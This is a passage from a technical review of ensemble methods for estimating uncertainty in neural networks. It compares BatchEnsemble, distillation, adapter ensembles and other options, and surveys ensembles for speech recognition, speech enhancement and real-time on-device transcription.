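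A deep ensemble of $k$ members needs $kmn$ weights for this layer, and BatchEnsemble needs $mn + k(m+n)$. If $m = n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$, that is 5 million against

$$1{,}000{,}000 + 5 \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}010{,}000$$

The number of operations doesn't fall in the same way. The system never has to build the matrix $W_i$, because it can rescale the layer's inputs and outputs instead:

$$W_i^\top x = \bigl(W^\top (x \circ r_i)\bigr) \circ s_i$$

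But $x \circ r_i$ differs for every member, so the multiplication by $W$ has to be done five times. That takes 5 million multiplications, plus 10,000 for the rescaling, slightly more than a deep ensemble needs.

Any gain in speed comes from running the five rescaled inputs as one batch. As with dropout passes, the batch can take little longer than running one network if the GPU has idle capacity, and about as long as running five if it doesn't. Some chips for small devices can't process batches at all.

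The published training times vary accordingly. In Thuy and Benoit's tests, a BatchEnsemble of ten took 1.5 times as long to train as one network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 minutes for one network, 61 for a BatchEnsemble of four and 75 for a deep ensemble of four. Its network had 11 million weights, so it probably kept the GPU far busier than Thuy and Benoit's did.

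Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) introduced the method in *BatchEnsemble*. On CIFAR-100, a BatchEnsemble of four members raised accuracy from 78.3% to 80.3%, while a deep ensemble of four separate networks reached 81.0%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 95.3% to 95.9%, compared with 96.3% for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble therefore kept about three-quarters of the deep ensemble's gain on CIFAR-100 and three-fifths on CIFAR-10, using about a third of the memory and prediction time. On corrupted photographs, it was better calibrated on average than dropout. In machine translation, it slightly improved the model's probabilities but not the translations.

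### Do BatchEnsemble's members differ enough?

Two papers from early 2026 disagree about whether BatchEnsemble is an adequate substitute for a deep ensemble. Zamyatin and colleagues trained ensembles of four on CIFAR-10 and concluded that BatchEnsemble behaves more like a single network:

| | One network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| ECE | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
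| NLL | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.152 |
| NLL on heavily corrupted photographs | 2.55 | 2.36 | 1.68 |
| AUROC for detecting house numbers | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| Mutual information on house numbers | – | 0.010 | 0.277 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against BatchEnsemble. House numbers are unlike anything in CIFAR-10, and the deep ensemble's members made very different predictions for them, while the predictions of BatchEnsemble's members hardly differed. Zamyatin and colleagues then trained a small BatchEnsemble network without convolutions on handwritten digits. Its members had almost the same weights and made almost the same predictions, even on pictures of clothes.

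BatchEnsemble can provably reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to a deep ensemble. Dividing one member's weight matrix entry by entry by another's always gives a rank-one matrix, which almost never happens with two separately trained networks. This restricts the weights but doesn't determine how much the members' predictions can differ.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion using tables and time series, such as house prices, census records and daily temperatures. BatchEnsemble matched or beat deep ensembles on most measures, including NLL, and clearly beat dropout overall. The ensembles had ten members, and the networks used for the tables had two layers of 32 units.

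Some of those ties mean little, because the single network did just as well on several datasets. The Californian house prices are better evidence. Houses with extreme values were moved from the training data to the test set, where the typical error was about 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, and about 0.54 for dropout and the single network. It is therefore unlikely that BatchEnsemble was behaving like a single network.

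BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble differed more in how much their members disagreed than in their overall scores. On the same shifted house prices, the epistemic part of the variance, which measures this disagreement, rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. On a dataset of vowel sounds, it rose more for BatchEnsemble. An engineer who replaces a deep ensemble with BatchEnsemble would therefore have to choose a new value for any threshold on disagreement.

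Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutions cause the poor results on images. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, and BatchEnsemble usually rescales only its input and output channels. They admit that this can't explain the failure on handwritten digits, where the network had no convolutions. Thuy and Benoit's results also cast doubt on the explanation, because their network was convolutional and its BatchEnsemble members disagreed on unfamiliar parts slightly more than separately trained networks did. When Zamyatin and colleagues tried a finer rescaling of the convolutions, the AUROC rose to 0.911, but accuracy fell to 93.1%.

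Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and the original ones to scale, because Wen and colleagues used larger networks and trained them three to five times as long. Network size alone can't explain the gap, since Thuy and Benoit's network was tiny. Training time might explain it, because Thuy and Benoit trained for 250 passes through the data, while Zamyatin and colleagues trained for 75.

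The starting values of the lists $r_i$ and $s_i$ are another candidate. Blørstad and colleagues and Thuy and Benoit started them as random signs, +1 or −1, which Wen and colleagues had found often makes members more diverse. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. With random signs, two members begin with uncorrelated weights, because about half the connections have opposite signs. With the Gaussian values, the expected cosine similarity of their weights (1 means the same direction) is roughly

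$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 0.5^2}\right)^2 = 0.64$$

so the members are already alike before training begins. This would apply to networks with and without convolutions. It is only a conjecture, since none of these studies repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with both kinds of starting values. Until someone does, engineers should measure how often the members disagree on data from the intended setting before they rely on BatchEnsemble's uncertainty.

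Tiny deep ensembles share even more of their weights between members than BatchEnsemble does. Many networks contain normalization layers, which standardize the values passing through and then multiply and shift them by learned amounts. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori) gave each member its own normalization layers and shared everything else. These layers hold only about 1% of a typical network's weights, so memory hardly grows.

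The method seems to keep little of the ensemble's benefit. With 15 members, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 73.9% to 74.7% for one design and fell from 76.4% to 75.2% for another. The method's NLL was worse than a deep ensemble's on all ten regression datasets. Ahmed and colleagues point out that they trained for low squared error instead of low NLL, which may explain some of the difference.

### Distilling an ensemble into one network

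Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. Training takes more computation, because the engineer must train all the members and then the student, but the deployed system stores and runs only one network. Ordinary distillation minimizes the loss $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, q)$ on each training input, so that the student's prediction $q$ matches the ensemble's average $\bar p$. The student can learn the ensemble's more moderate confidence along with its answers.

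A student model trained on the ensemble's average prediction can't learn how much the members disagree, because the average doesn't contain that information. If three members all give "yes" a probability of 50% for one input, and give 98%, 2% and 50% for another, the student's target is 50% both times.

Ensemble distribution distillation, which Malinin and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the student to predict the whole spread. The student outputs the parameters $\alpha(x)$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible list of class probabilities is. The loss uses the members' separate predictions $p_m$:

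$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \mathrm{Dir}\bigl(p_m \mid \alpha(x)\bigr)$$

For the first input above, the best Dirichlet is a very narrow peak at 50%. For the second, both parameters are about 0.42, so the curve is high near 0% and 100% and low in between. Its mutual information is about 0.34 nats, compared with 0.397 for the three members, so the student could retain most of their disagreement.

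But the student is trained to match that disagreement only on its training inputs. If the ensemble members were trained on the same examples, they will mostly agree on them, and the student will have few examples of a wide spread to learn from. Its spread is not guaranteed to widen on an unfamiliar input as the members' would. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a similar weakness in networks that learn to output a Dirichlet distribution without an ensemble, which tend to be overconfident far from the training data.

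### Spreading the members over video frames

A camera usually sees the same object in many successive frames, so a system can run one ensemble member per frame, in rotation. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023) did this in *You can have your ensemble and run it too* and averaged the predictions over the sequence. Each frame takes the same computation as it would with one network. The system still has to store all the members, although it might need only two in working memory at a time.

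One study tested five ensemble members on sequences of 11 frames, each showing one European traffic sign. It corrected the temperatures of all the methods on single frames.

| | Predictions averaged | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on rare signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one frame | 1 | 94.85% | 0.21% | 87.4% |
| One network, all frames | 11 | 97.34% | 2.88% | 87.7% |
| Five members taking turns | 11 | 97.60% | 2.25% | 89.5% |
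| Five members on every frame | 55 | 97.64% | 2.25% | 89.4% |

Running the five networks in turn, one per frame, gave almost the same results as running all five on every frame, with a fifth of the computation. This makes sense, since both versions average over the same five networks, and the frames are so similar that running every network on each one adds little. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from using more frames, which a single network can also do. Using several networks helped most clearly on rare signs, though that test had only 625 sequences.

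Averaging over frames made calibration worse for every method, probably for the same reason that ensembles of calibrated networks are underconfident. Choosing the temperature on whole sequences would probably correct much of this. Temperature scaling removed most of the ensemble's advantage at detecting types of sign absent from the training data. Before scaling, detection was correct 89.5% of the time for one network and 91.9% for the ensemble's members used in turn. After scaling, the figures were 91.6% and 91.9%.

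The method works only when successive inputs show the same thing. On a single medical scan or an unrelated series of photographs, it amounts to running one network. In a video, another component has to track each object to determine which predictions to average. At the 15 frames a second used in these tests, a new sign is in view for about 0.27 seconds before the last of the five members processes it, so the first predictions, which are the most urgent, benefit least from averaging. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, since two members may differ only because the sign was blurred in one of the frames.

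### One network and one pass

Some methods use a single network instead of an ensemble and estimate uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training data. They measure this distance between features, which are the values a network computes just before its last layer. An ordinary network might give a letter B the same features as the digit 8, and no later calculation could tell them apart. These methods therefore constrain the layers during training so that very different inputs keep different features.

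The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Deep deterministic uncertainty fits a mixture of Gaussians to the network's features for the training data. It treats a new input as unfamiliar if it falls in a region with few training examples, and uses the entropy of the network's ordinary output to estimate whether a familiar input is ambiguous.

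According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SNGP matches a deep ensemble's calibration and its detection of unfamiliar inputs with close to the computation of one forward pass. They also cite a 2022 warning that the reliability of such estimates depends on the network's design and training. Such a method is a strong option when the main aim is to reject unfamiliar inputs quickly. It doesn't correct the mistakes that averaging several solutions would, so there is less reason to expect it to improve accuracy as much as an ensemble does.

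### Adapter ensembles for large language models

Storing five fine-tuned copies of a large language model is often impractical. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 GB, so five copies take 80 GB. Low-rank adapters avoid most of this. The engineer freezes the pretrained weights $W$ and trains only a small correction for each member:

$$W_i = W + B_i A_i$$

When $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B_i$ might have 8 columns and $A_i$ 8 rows. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$, so five adapters add about 2% to the storage for $W$. If the proportions are similar throughout the model, the ensemble takes a little over 16 GB.

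As with BatchEnsemble, storage falls much more than computation. The members' intermediate results differ from the first adapted layer onwards, so each member needs its own pass through the model. A GPU with spare capacity can run these passes as a batch.

The adapters' disagreement needs the same scrutiny as BatchEnsemble's. Every $B_i$ usually starts at zero, so all the members initially make the same predictions and differ only in the random values of $A_i$ and the order of the training examples. Like other fine-tuned ensembles, they also share the pretrained model's mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2025 analysis by Kirsch, which found that shared weights in large models can make an ensemble behave as if it had far fewer members.

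## What do ensembles add in speech recognition?

Averaging several speech recognisers reduces their errors and gives the correct words higher probabilities. The case for using an ensemble to identify the wrong words is weaker, because in several tests a change to a single network helped as much and required little computing. Most of this evidence also comes from recognisers that are small by current standards.

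### How a recogniser produces a transcript

Many recognisers turn a recording into text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the recognisers in the main ensemble experiments choose from 5,000 of them. At each step, the network takes the audio $x$ and the tokens so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole transcript $y$ with $L$ tokens is the product of these:

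$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

Taking the most probable token at every step can miss the best transcript. Suppose a network gives "I" a probability of 60% and "ice" 40%. After "I", the most probable word is "scream" at 50%, and after "ice" it is "cream" at 90%. Always taking the most probable word gives "I scream", with a probability of 30%. Beam search extends several partial transcripts at every step and keeps only the best few. A beam of two keeps both "I" and "ice", so it finds "ice cream", with a probability of 36%.

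The entropy of a classifier's prediction is a sum over its classes. For a transcript, the sum runs over every possible sequence of tokens, and a vocabulary of 5,000 allows about $10^{74}$ sequences of just 20 tokens. The network would have to score each one, so nobody can compute the entropy exactly. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, approximate it from the $B$ transcripts that beam search has already found:

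$$\hat H = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\pi_b}{L_b} \log P(y_b \mid x)$$

Here $L_b$ is the length of transcript $b$ in tokens, and $\pi_b$ is its share of the beam's total probability. For "ice cream" and "I scream", the shares are 55% and 45%, and the estimate is 0.55 nats per token. The two transcripts account for only 66% of the probability, and the estimate leaves out the rest.

Dividing by the length matters because long transcripts have low probabilities even when the network assigns a high probability to every word. A transcript of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of only 36%. One score measures how well uncertainty identifies bad transcripts, where 0% is random and 100% is perfect. On recordings of meetings, dividing by length raised this score from 27% to 67%.

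### Averaging at each token or over whole transcripts

An ensemble of recognisers can average its members' probabilities at every token and then multiply, or multiply first and then average the probabilities of whole transcripts:

$$P_{\text{token}} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P_m(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

$$P_{\text{sequence}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{l=1}^{L} P_m(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

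Token-level averaging weights the members equally at every token, while sequence-level averaging weights each member in proportion to the probability it gave to the transcript so far. Suppose one member gave that transcript a probability of 9% and another gave it 1%, and they now give the next token 20% and 80%. Token-level averaging gives the next token a probability of 50%, while sequence-level averaging gives it $0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 26\%$.

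These weights can become very uneven in a long sentence. If one member gives every token a probability of 90% and another gives every token 80%, the more confident one has 91% of the weight after 20 tokens, and the pair behaves much like a single network. That may be one reason token-level averaging gave fewer errors in Malinin and Gales's experiments. They suspect token-level averaging also suits beam search, which makes its decisions token by token, but they say the cause remains unclear.

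### Fewer errors on audiobooks and meetings

Malinin and Gales trained six speech recognisers of the same design on 960 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, each with a different random seed. They tested them on clean audiobook recordings, on harder and noisier ones, and on recorded meetings. The word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is averaged over the tokens of the correct transcript.

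| | Clean speech | Harder speech | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, one network | 5.6% | 14.7% | 78.7% |
| WER, six networks, sequence-level | 4.5% | 12.6% | 53.4% |
| WER, six networks, token-level | 4.2% | 11.3% | 50.4% |
| NLL, one network | 0.34 | 0.86 | 5.78 |
| NLL, six networks, sequence-level | 0.23 | 0.58 | 4.62 |
| NLL, six networks, token-level | 0.20 | 0.48 | 4.05 |

With token-level averaging, the ensemble made about a quarter fewer errors than a single network on both sets of audiobooks. The NLL fell by more than 40%, which means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose from 71% to 82% on clean speech and from 42% to 62% on harder speech. Malinin and Gales report no temperature correction for the single networks, so part of the NLL gain may reflect overconfidence that a method that needs less computing could have fixed.

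The gain on meetings is the largest but also the least certain, because the WER of a single network varied widely between training runs. An ensemble with a WER of 50% is still of little use for transcribing a meeting.

Two or three recognisers gave most of the improvement. Using so few saves a lot of computing, since Malinin and Gales report a training time of eight days on eight GPUs. They also tried building all six members from copies saved near the end of a single training run. This ensemble had a WER of 5.3% on clean speech and 13.9% on harder speech, so it kept less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy, but it kept half of the gain in NLL.

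A better single network can reduce errors much more than an ensemble of weaker ones. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, used one recogniser trained on the same 960 hours of audio. Its word error rate was 2.7% on the clean recordings and 6.0% on the harder ones, compared with 4.2% and 11.3% for the six-network ensemble. The recogniser had a different design, was trained on artificially distorted versions of the audio, and used a language model trained on thousands of books. An engineer could build an ensemble from this recogniser too, but the 2020 results don't show how much that would add.

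### Finding the wrong sentences and tokens

People who correct transcripts want to start with the worst ones. Malinin and Gales simulated this by replacing transcripts with the correct text, most uncertain first, and recording how fast the errors disappeared. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0% if the order is no better than random and 100% if it is perfect.

They compared total uncertainty with several measures of disagreement between the members, including the mutual information from the entropy decomposition. Since they used only the top transcript for this test, their best measure of total uncertainty was the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the ensemble's probability for each token. For single tokens, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, averaged over different thresholds.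 Flagging tokens at random gives an AUPR equal to the overall error rate. The table gives the best score for each kind of measure.

| | Clean speech | Harder speech | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, total uncertainty | 65.9% | 71.7% | 66.8% |
| Sentences, disagreement | 61.0% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Tokens, total uncertainty | 0.363 | 0.433 | 0.746 |
| Tokens, disagreement | 0.334 | 0.415 | 0.723 |
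| Tokens, random flagging | 0.038 | 0.102 | 0.412 |

Total uncertainty detected errors better than disagreement did in every case. This weakens one argument for using an ensemble, because a single network also provides a measure of total uncertainty, whereas measuring disagreement requires several networks. But the total uncertainty in the table comes from the averaged predictions of six networks. Malinin and Gales did not report how well a single network's probabilities detected errors, so the gain from averaging is unknown here.

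The probability of the chosen token also worked better than the entropy over the whole vocabulary. Entropy rises when a network is unsure between two spellings, even if it chooses the right one. Neither measure can flag a word that the recogniser left out, because there is no token to score.

### Detecting unfamiliar speech

In tests by Malinin and Gales, disagreement did not improve on total uncertainty, even on inputs unlike the training data, where it should be most useful. They measured how well each separates ordinary audiobook recordings from three other kinds of speech. Both had an AUROC of 0.770 on harder audiobooks and 0.999 on French, which the networks had never been trained on. On meetings, total uncertainty scored 0.979 and disagreement 0.974. The ensemble from one training run, which takes less compute, was almost as good, with 0.960 on meetings.

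Comparing the members' finished transcripts gave worse results than comparing their probabilities. Measuring how many words differed between transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.718 on the harder audiobooks. Comparing transcripts also takes more computing, because every member needs its own beam search.

Translation gave the opposite result. Malinin and Gales trained ten networks to translate English into German, then gave them German sentences. The networks often copied the input with high confidence, so total uncertainty was lower on German sentences than on English ones. Its AUROC for detecting the German sentences was at most 0.408, which is worse than guessing, while the best measure of disagreement between the networks reached 0.900. A speech recogniser can't copy audio into text, which is probably why its confidence falls when the language changes.

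Newer recognisers may be less safe in this respect because they sometimes output fluent text that nobody spoke. If they assign this text high confidence, their errors would resemble the copied sentences more than the garbled French, and disagreement between ensemble members might be more useful than it was in 2020. This conjecture needs testing on recordings that trigger such errors.

### Word confidence on TED talks

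Users usually want to know which words to check, so Oneață and colleagues combined the uncertainties of each word's tokens into one score. Adding the token uncertainties worked better than averaging them, because words with more tokens were more often wrong. Dividing by length helped for whole transcripts, where the aim was to predict an error rate, which already takes length into account.

One test of ensembles used 2.6 hours of TED talks and recognisers trained only on audiobooks. The main network produced the transcript, with a word error rate of 13.3%. Four other networks of the same design received this transcript word by word and supplied only probabilities. The networks therefore all had the same preceding tokens at each step, so their probabilities for each token were simple to average. Here the AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct words from wrong ones.

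| | AUROC | AUPR for wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| One briefly trained network | 0.758 | 0.286 |
| Four such networks averaged | 0.789 | 0.309 |
| One such network, temperature scaled | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Four averaged, with temperature scaling | 0.816 | 0.346 |
| Main network | 0.776 | 0.350 |
| Main network, temperature scaled | 0.835 | 0.422 |
| Main network, temperature scaled, 64 dropout passes | 0.855 | 0.436 |

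Temperature scaling alone improved the ranking of words slightly more than averaging four networks did, and the two together improved it more than either. Temperature scaling leaves the order of the tokens at each step unchanged, but it can change the order of the words because each word's score was a sum of entropies, and a new temperature changes the entropy of some predictions more than others. The temperature was fitted on other TED talks with known transcripts. An engineer without transcripts from the intended setting could still average networks but might have to fit the temperature on less suitable speech.

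The main network with temperature scaling beat the corrected ensemble by a clear margin. But the comparison is unfair to ensembles, because limited computing allowed the four networks only 10 passes through the training data, while the main network had 120. Their WER on clean audiobooks was about 5.5%, twice that of the main network. Four fully trained networks might well have done better than the main network alone, but Oneață and colleagues could not test this. Their result does show that, with a fixed amount of computing for training, four weak networks can do worse than one good one.

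For the main network, replacing the entropy with the log-probability of the most probable token raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.800 before any temperature scaling. This change requires no extra computing, and its gain is nearly as large as the gain from averaging four networks.

### When averaging deletes words

Averaging can also make a transcript worse. Some recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which labels each short slice of audio, called a frame, with a token or a blank. The system then merges repeated tokens and removes the blanks. Unlike the recognisers above, a CTC network doesn't use its earlier output to predict the next label.

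Rumberg, Gebauer and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Connectionist Temporal Classification Based Automatic Speech Recognition*, averaged 50 dropout passes of CTC networks frame by frame. The uncertainty estimates did not improve, and the number of missing tokens rose by about 25%. This happens because different passes can place the same token in slightly different frames. Suppose one pass gives "t" a probability of 90% in the third frame and 2% in the fourth, and another pass does the reverse. The average is 46% in both frames. If the remaining 54% goes to the blank symbol, the blank is the most likely output in both frames and the "t" disappears, even though both passes had recognised it.

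Rumberg and colleagues avoided this by calculating the uncertainty of each pass separately, lining up the transcripts, and averaging the uncertainties. But a better formula for a single network improved the estimates more. It adds up only the probabilities of labels that would change the final text, so uncertainty about exactly when a sound ends no longer counts as uncertainty about what the sound is. On the German part of Common Voice, a public collection of read speech, this raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.71 to 0.89. Averaging the same measure over 50 passes raised the ratio to 0.90 but took 50 times the computation.

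These were dropout passes of one network. Separately trained networks might give better uncertainty estimates, but differences in timing would probably affect them at least as much, since nothing in their training makes them place a token in the same frame. Rumberg and colleagues also expect that an ensemble's usefulness may differ on unfamiliar speech, which they did not test.

### Removing noise and predicting intelligibility

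Speech enhancement removes background noise from a recording before it reaches a listener or a speech recogniser. The network outputs a set of numbers, so this is a regression task, and the outputs of several networks can be averaged without the complications of beam search. Fang, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared 16-network ensembles against dropout and against single networks in *Integrating Uncertainty into Neural Network-based Speech Enhancement*. PESQ is a standard estimate of perceived sound quality, and SI-SDR measures how close the result is to the clean recording. Higher is better for both.

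| | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| One network, squared error | 2.48 | 16.84 |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 2.53 | 16.88 |
| Ensemble of 16 | 2.66 | 17.16 |
| One network trained directly for SI-SDR | 2.63 | 17.49 |
| One network with learned variance | 2.69 | 17.54 |
| Ensemble of 16 with learned variance | 2.83 | 17.90 |

The ensemble of 16 networks did better than dropout, but training a single network for a different objective helped about as much. This network learns a variance that estimates how uncertain each part of the sound is, and it uses that estimate to avoid removing too much speech. It matched the plain ensemble on PESQ and did slightly better on SI-SDR. Averaging 16 such networks gave the best results, although some of the differences are small compared with the variation between recordings.

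Ensembles made a clearer difference to the uncertainty estimates. Fang and colleagues removed parts of each recording, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how far the remaining error was from the lowest possible. The gap was 0.110 for the learned variance, 0.094 for disagreement between the members and 0.067 for both together. The learned variance therefore doesn't replace disagreement here, and the improvement from combining them supports the full method that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed. Disagreement became more informative as the ensemble grew, but going from 16 to 32 members added little. A single network may also be able to capture both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Speech Enhancement Using Complex Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) reports that one did so without extra computing.

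A recogniser's uncertainty can also predict how well people will understand a recording. Tu, Ma and Barker (2022), in *Unsupervised Uncertainty Measures of Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-intrusive Speech Intelligibility Prediction*, fine-tuned six copies of one pretrained recogniser with different random seeds. On short, noisy commands, the ensemble's confidence had a correlation of 0.937 with the share of words that listeners got right. The best standard measure reached 0.928 but needs a clean copy of the recording for comparison, which is rarely available outside a laboratory.

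The result depended heavily on the training data. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the recognisers on clean commands only, the correlation fell to 0.521. It was 0.925 when they trained with different noises from those in the test. The recognisers therefore had to be trained on noise, but not on the same noise as in the test.

When people with hearing loss listened to hearing-aid recordings, their results had a correlation of 0.768 with the ensemble's negative entropy, compared with 0.621 for the baseline of a public competition. With new listeners or hearing aids, the correlations were 0.734 for the ensemble and 0.529 for the baseline. Counting the words the recognisers got right was nearly as good, at 0.731 in the first test and 0.717 in the second, but it requires the correct transcript. The results show that uncertainty is useful for this purpose, but not that an ensemble is needed, because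 Tu and colleagues did not test a single recogniser's uncertainty.

### Tests on current recognisers

Few published studies test deep ensembles on the large speech recognisers of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent ones combine recognisers of different designs, which differ in their training data as well as their starting weights.

*Sommelier* (2026), a system that prepares recorded conversations as training data, combines OpenAI's Whisper with two other recognisers, Canary and Parakeet. It aligns the three transcripts and chooses each word by vote. On audiobooks and TED talks, this reduced the word error rate from 6.26% for Whisper alone to 3.92%, but processing took about three times as long. Combining recognisers therefore still improves accuracy, even from a much higher starting level than in 2020. Part of the gain may come from the other two recognisers being better than Whisper on these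 recordings, and the test did not cover uncertainty.

Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *Pisets*, tested uncertainty estimates on seven Russian lecture recordings of 20 to 40 minutes each. They compared three signs that a word was doubtful: a low probability from Whisper, disagreement from a smaller recogniser called Wav2Vec2, and a different answer from Whisper when the audio was stretched by a third. Neither kind of disagreement, alone or combined with Whisper's probabilities, was reliably better than the probabilities alone. Not counting words that Whisper had left out, marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, seven times as many as random marking would catch.

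This agrees with the 2020 finding that disagreement is not the best guide to errors, though here the comparison was with a single network's confidence. It is still weak evidence against deep ensembles, because seven recordings are too few to separate similar methods. Wav2Vec2 was also the weaker recogniser, so many of its disagreements with Whisper were probably its own mistakes. Several equally good copies of Whisper would raise fewer false alarms, but engineers would have to make them by fine-tuning Whisper, so the copies would share many of its mistakes. Other recent work, such as *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025), fine-tunes a single Whisper network to output a confidence for each word.

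## Why do real-time speech recognisers rely on other confidence estimates?

Real-time recognisers usually take their confidence scores from a single network, because it has already computed most of the values needed for the scores. An ensemble of five needs about five times the computation and memory. A phone often can't provide that. A server usually can, but it then handles only about a fifth as many speakers. The 2021 paper that described ensembles as too computationally demanding for speech recognition did not measure how much computation they needed. A group in Karlsruhe had run one in real time in 2020.

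### Keeping up with the speaker

A streaming recogniser produces text while the person is still talking. It collects a short chunk of audio, processes it together with stored results from earlier chunks, and outputs any new words. To keep up, it must finish processing each chunk by the time it has collected the next one.

The real-time factor is the processing time divided by the duration of the audio, so a live system must stay below 1. Many recent papers report the inverse, the seconds of audio processed per second of computing, for which higher is better. A real-time factor of 0.3 is an inverse of about 3.3. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of recognisers, uses the inverse because it makes speed-ups easier to read.

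Suppose one recogniser has a real-time factor of 0.3 on a phone's processor. An ensemble of five, run one after another, has a factor of 1.5, so it takes 15 seconds to process a ten-second utterance and finishes about five seconds after the speaker stops. The delay grows with the length of the speech, reaching 30 seconds for a minute of talking. An ensemble of three has a factor of 0.9, which is just fast enough, but it falls behind if another app slows the processor enough to increase processing time by more than about 11%.

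A system that keeps up still adds some delay. If a chunk lasts $d$ seconds and the real-time factor is $r$, a sound at the start of the chunk waits for the rest of the chunk and then for the processing:

$$\text{delay} \approx d + rd = d(1 + r)$$

With chunks of 0.56 seconds, this is 0.73 seconds for the single recogniser and 1.06 seconds for three members in turn.

The members could run at the same time on separate processors, but averaging their predictions at every token, which gave the fewest errors in Malinin and Gales's experiments, limits the benefit. Each member needs the chosen token before it can predict the next one, so all of them wait for the slowest member at every token. If each member is late on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, a single network has at least one delay in 18% of 20-token sentences, and a five-member ensemble has one in 63%. Voting on finished transcripts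 avoids these waits, but a live system then cannot output any words until the vote.

### What fits on a phone or laptop

In *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for a recogniser that could run on ordinary devices without a GPU, ideally in less than 1 GB. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron, which has about 600 million weights and was designed for streaming. In its original form it took up 2.47 GB and processed audio at 2.46 times real time (a real-time factor of 0.41). At that speed, an ensemble that ran its members one after another would keep up with live speech only if it had no more than two.

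The Microsoft team then rewrote the software and stored most weights in four bits each. This reduced the model to 0.67 GB and raised its speed to 7.2 times real time, but made it less accurate. Most of the speedup came from rewriting the software. An ensemble of five such models would have a real-time factor of 0.69, so it could keep up with speech, but it would need about 3.4 GB. Even two models would exceed the 1 GB target.

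The tests also used 32 cores of a server chip, which is much more powerful than a phone's processor. A device half as fast could run at most three members in real time. Shorter chunks leave less time for extra members because every chunk has a fixed overhead. With chunks of 0.16 seconds, Banfic and colleagues estimate that a device half as fast would run one recogniser at only 1.3 times real-time speed, which is too slow to add a second. Extra members can't run in parallel on other cores when one recogniser already occupies all of them.

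Some recognisers can't keep up with live speech even when run as a single model. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate model in these tests when processing whole recordings, with a word error rate of 5.9%. When it processed audio in chunks on the same processor, it ran at about half real-time speed and its error rate rose to 10.5%.

### The claim that ensembles are too expensive

In *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for RNN Transducers*, Wang, Soltau and colleagues (2021) at Google wanted to alert medical staff to doubtful words in medical transcripts, because a recogniser that confuses two similar-sounding drugs can harm a patient. They describe ensembles as very effective, citing the 2017 deep ensembles paper, but "computationally too expensive for ASR [automatic speech recognition] systems". They give no timings and do not test an ensemble.

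Their reason is plausible for the system they had in mind, which transcribes conversations of up to an hour as they happen. It is less convincing for medical transcription in general. If a doctor dictates a note and somebody checks it that afternoon, the confidence scores don't have to be ready within a second.

They instead built a small network, now usually called a confidence estimation module, to assess the recogniser's output. Their recogniser was a transducer, which records the point in the audio at which it produces each token. For each token, the module takes as input the recogniser's internal representation of the sound around that point and a list of numbers that represents the token. It then uses these inputs and the neighbouring tokens to estimate the probability that the token is correct. A word's score is the average of its tokens' probabilities. The module has about 4 million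 weights.

To train the module, Wang and colleagues ran the recogniser on speech with known transcripts and marked each word as right or wrong. If a word was wrong, they marked all its tokens as wrong, even those that matched the transcript. This catches errors such as transcribing "song" as "son g", which comparing tokens alone would miss. Using three short frames of audio per token gave the best results. Searching the whole recording was slower and less accurate.

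Their main measure was normalised cross entropy (NCE), which compares the scores with a constant guess. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in word $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the word is right and 0 if it is wrong. The negative log-likelihood of the scores is

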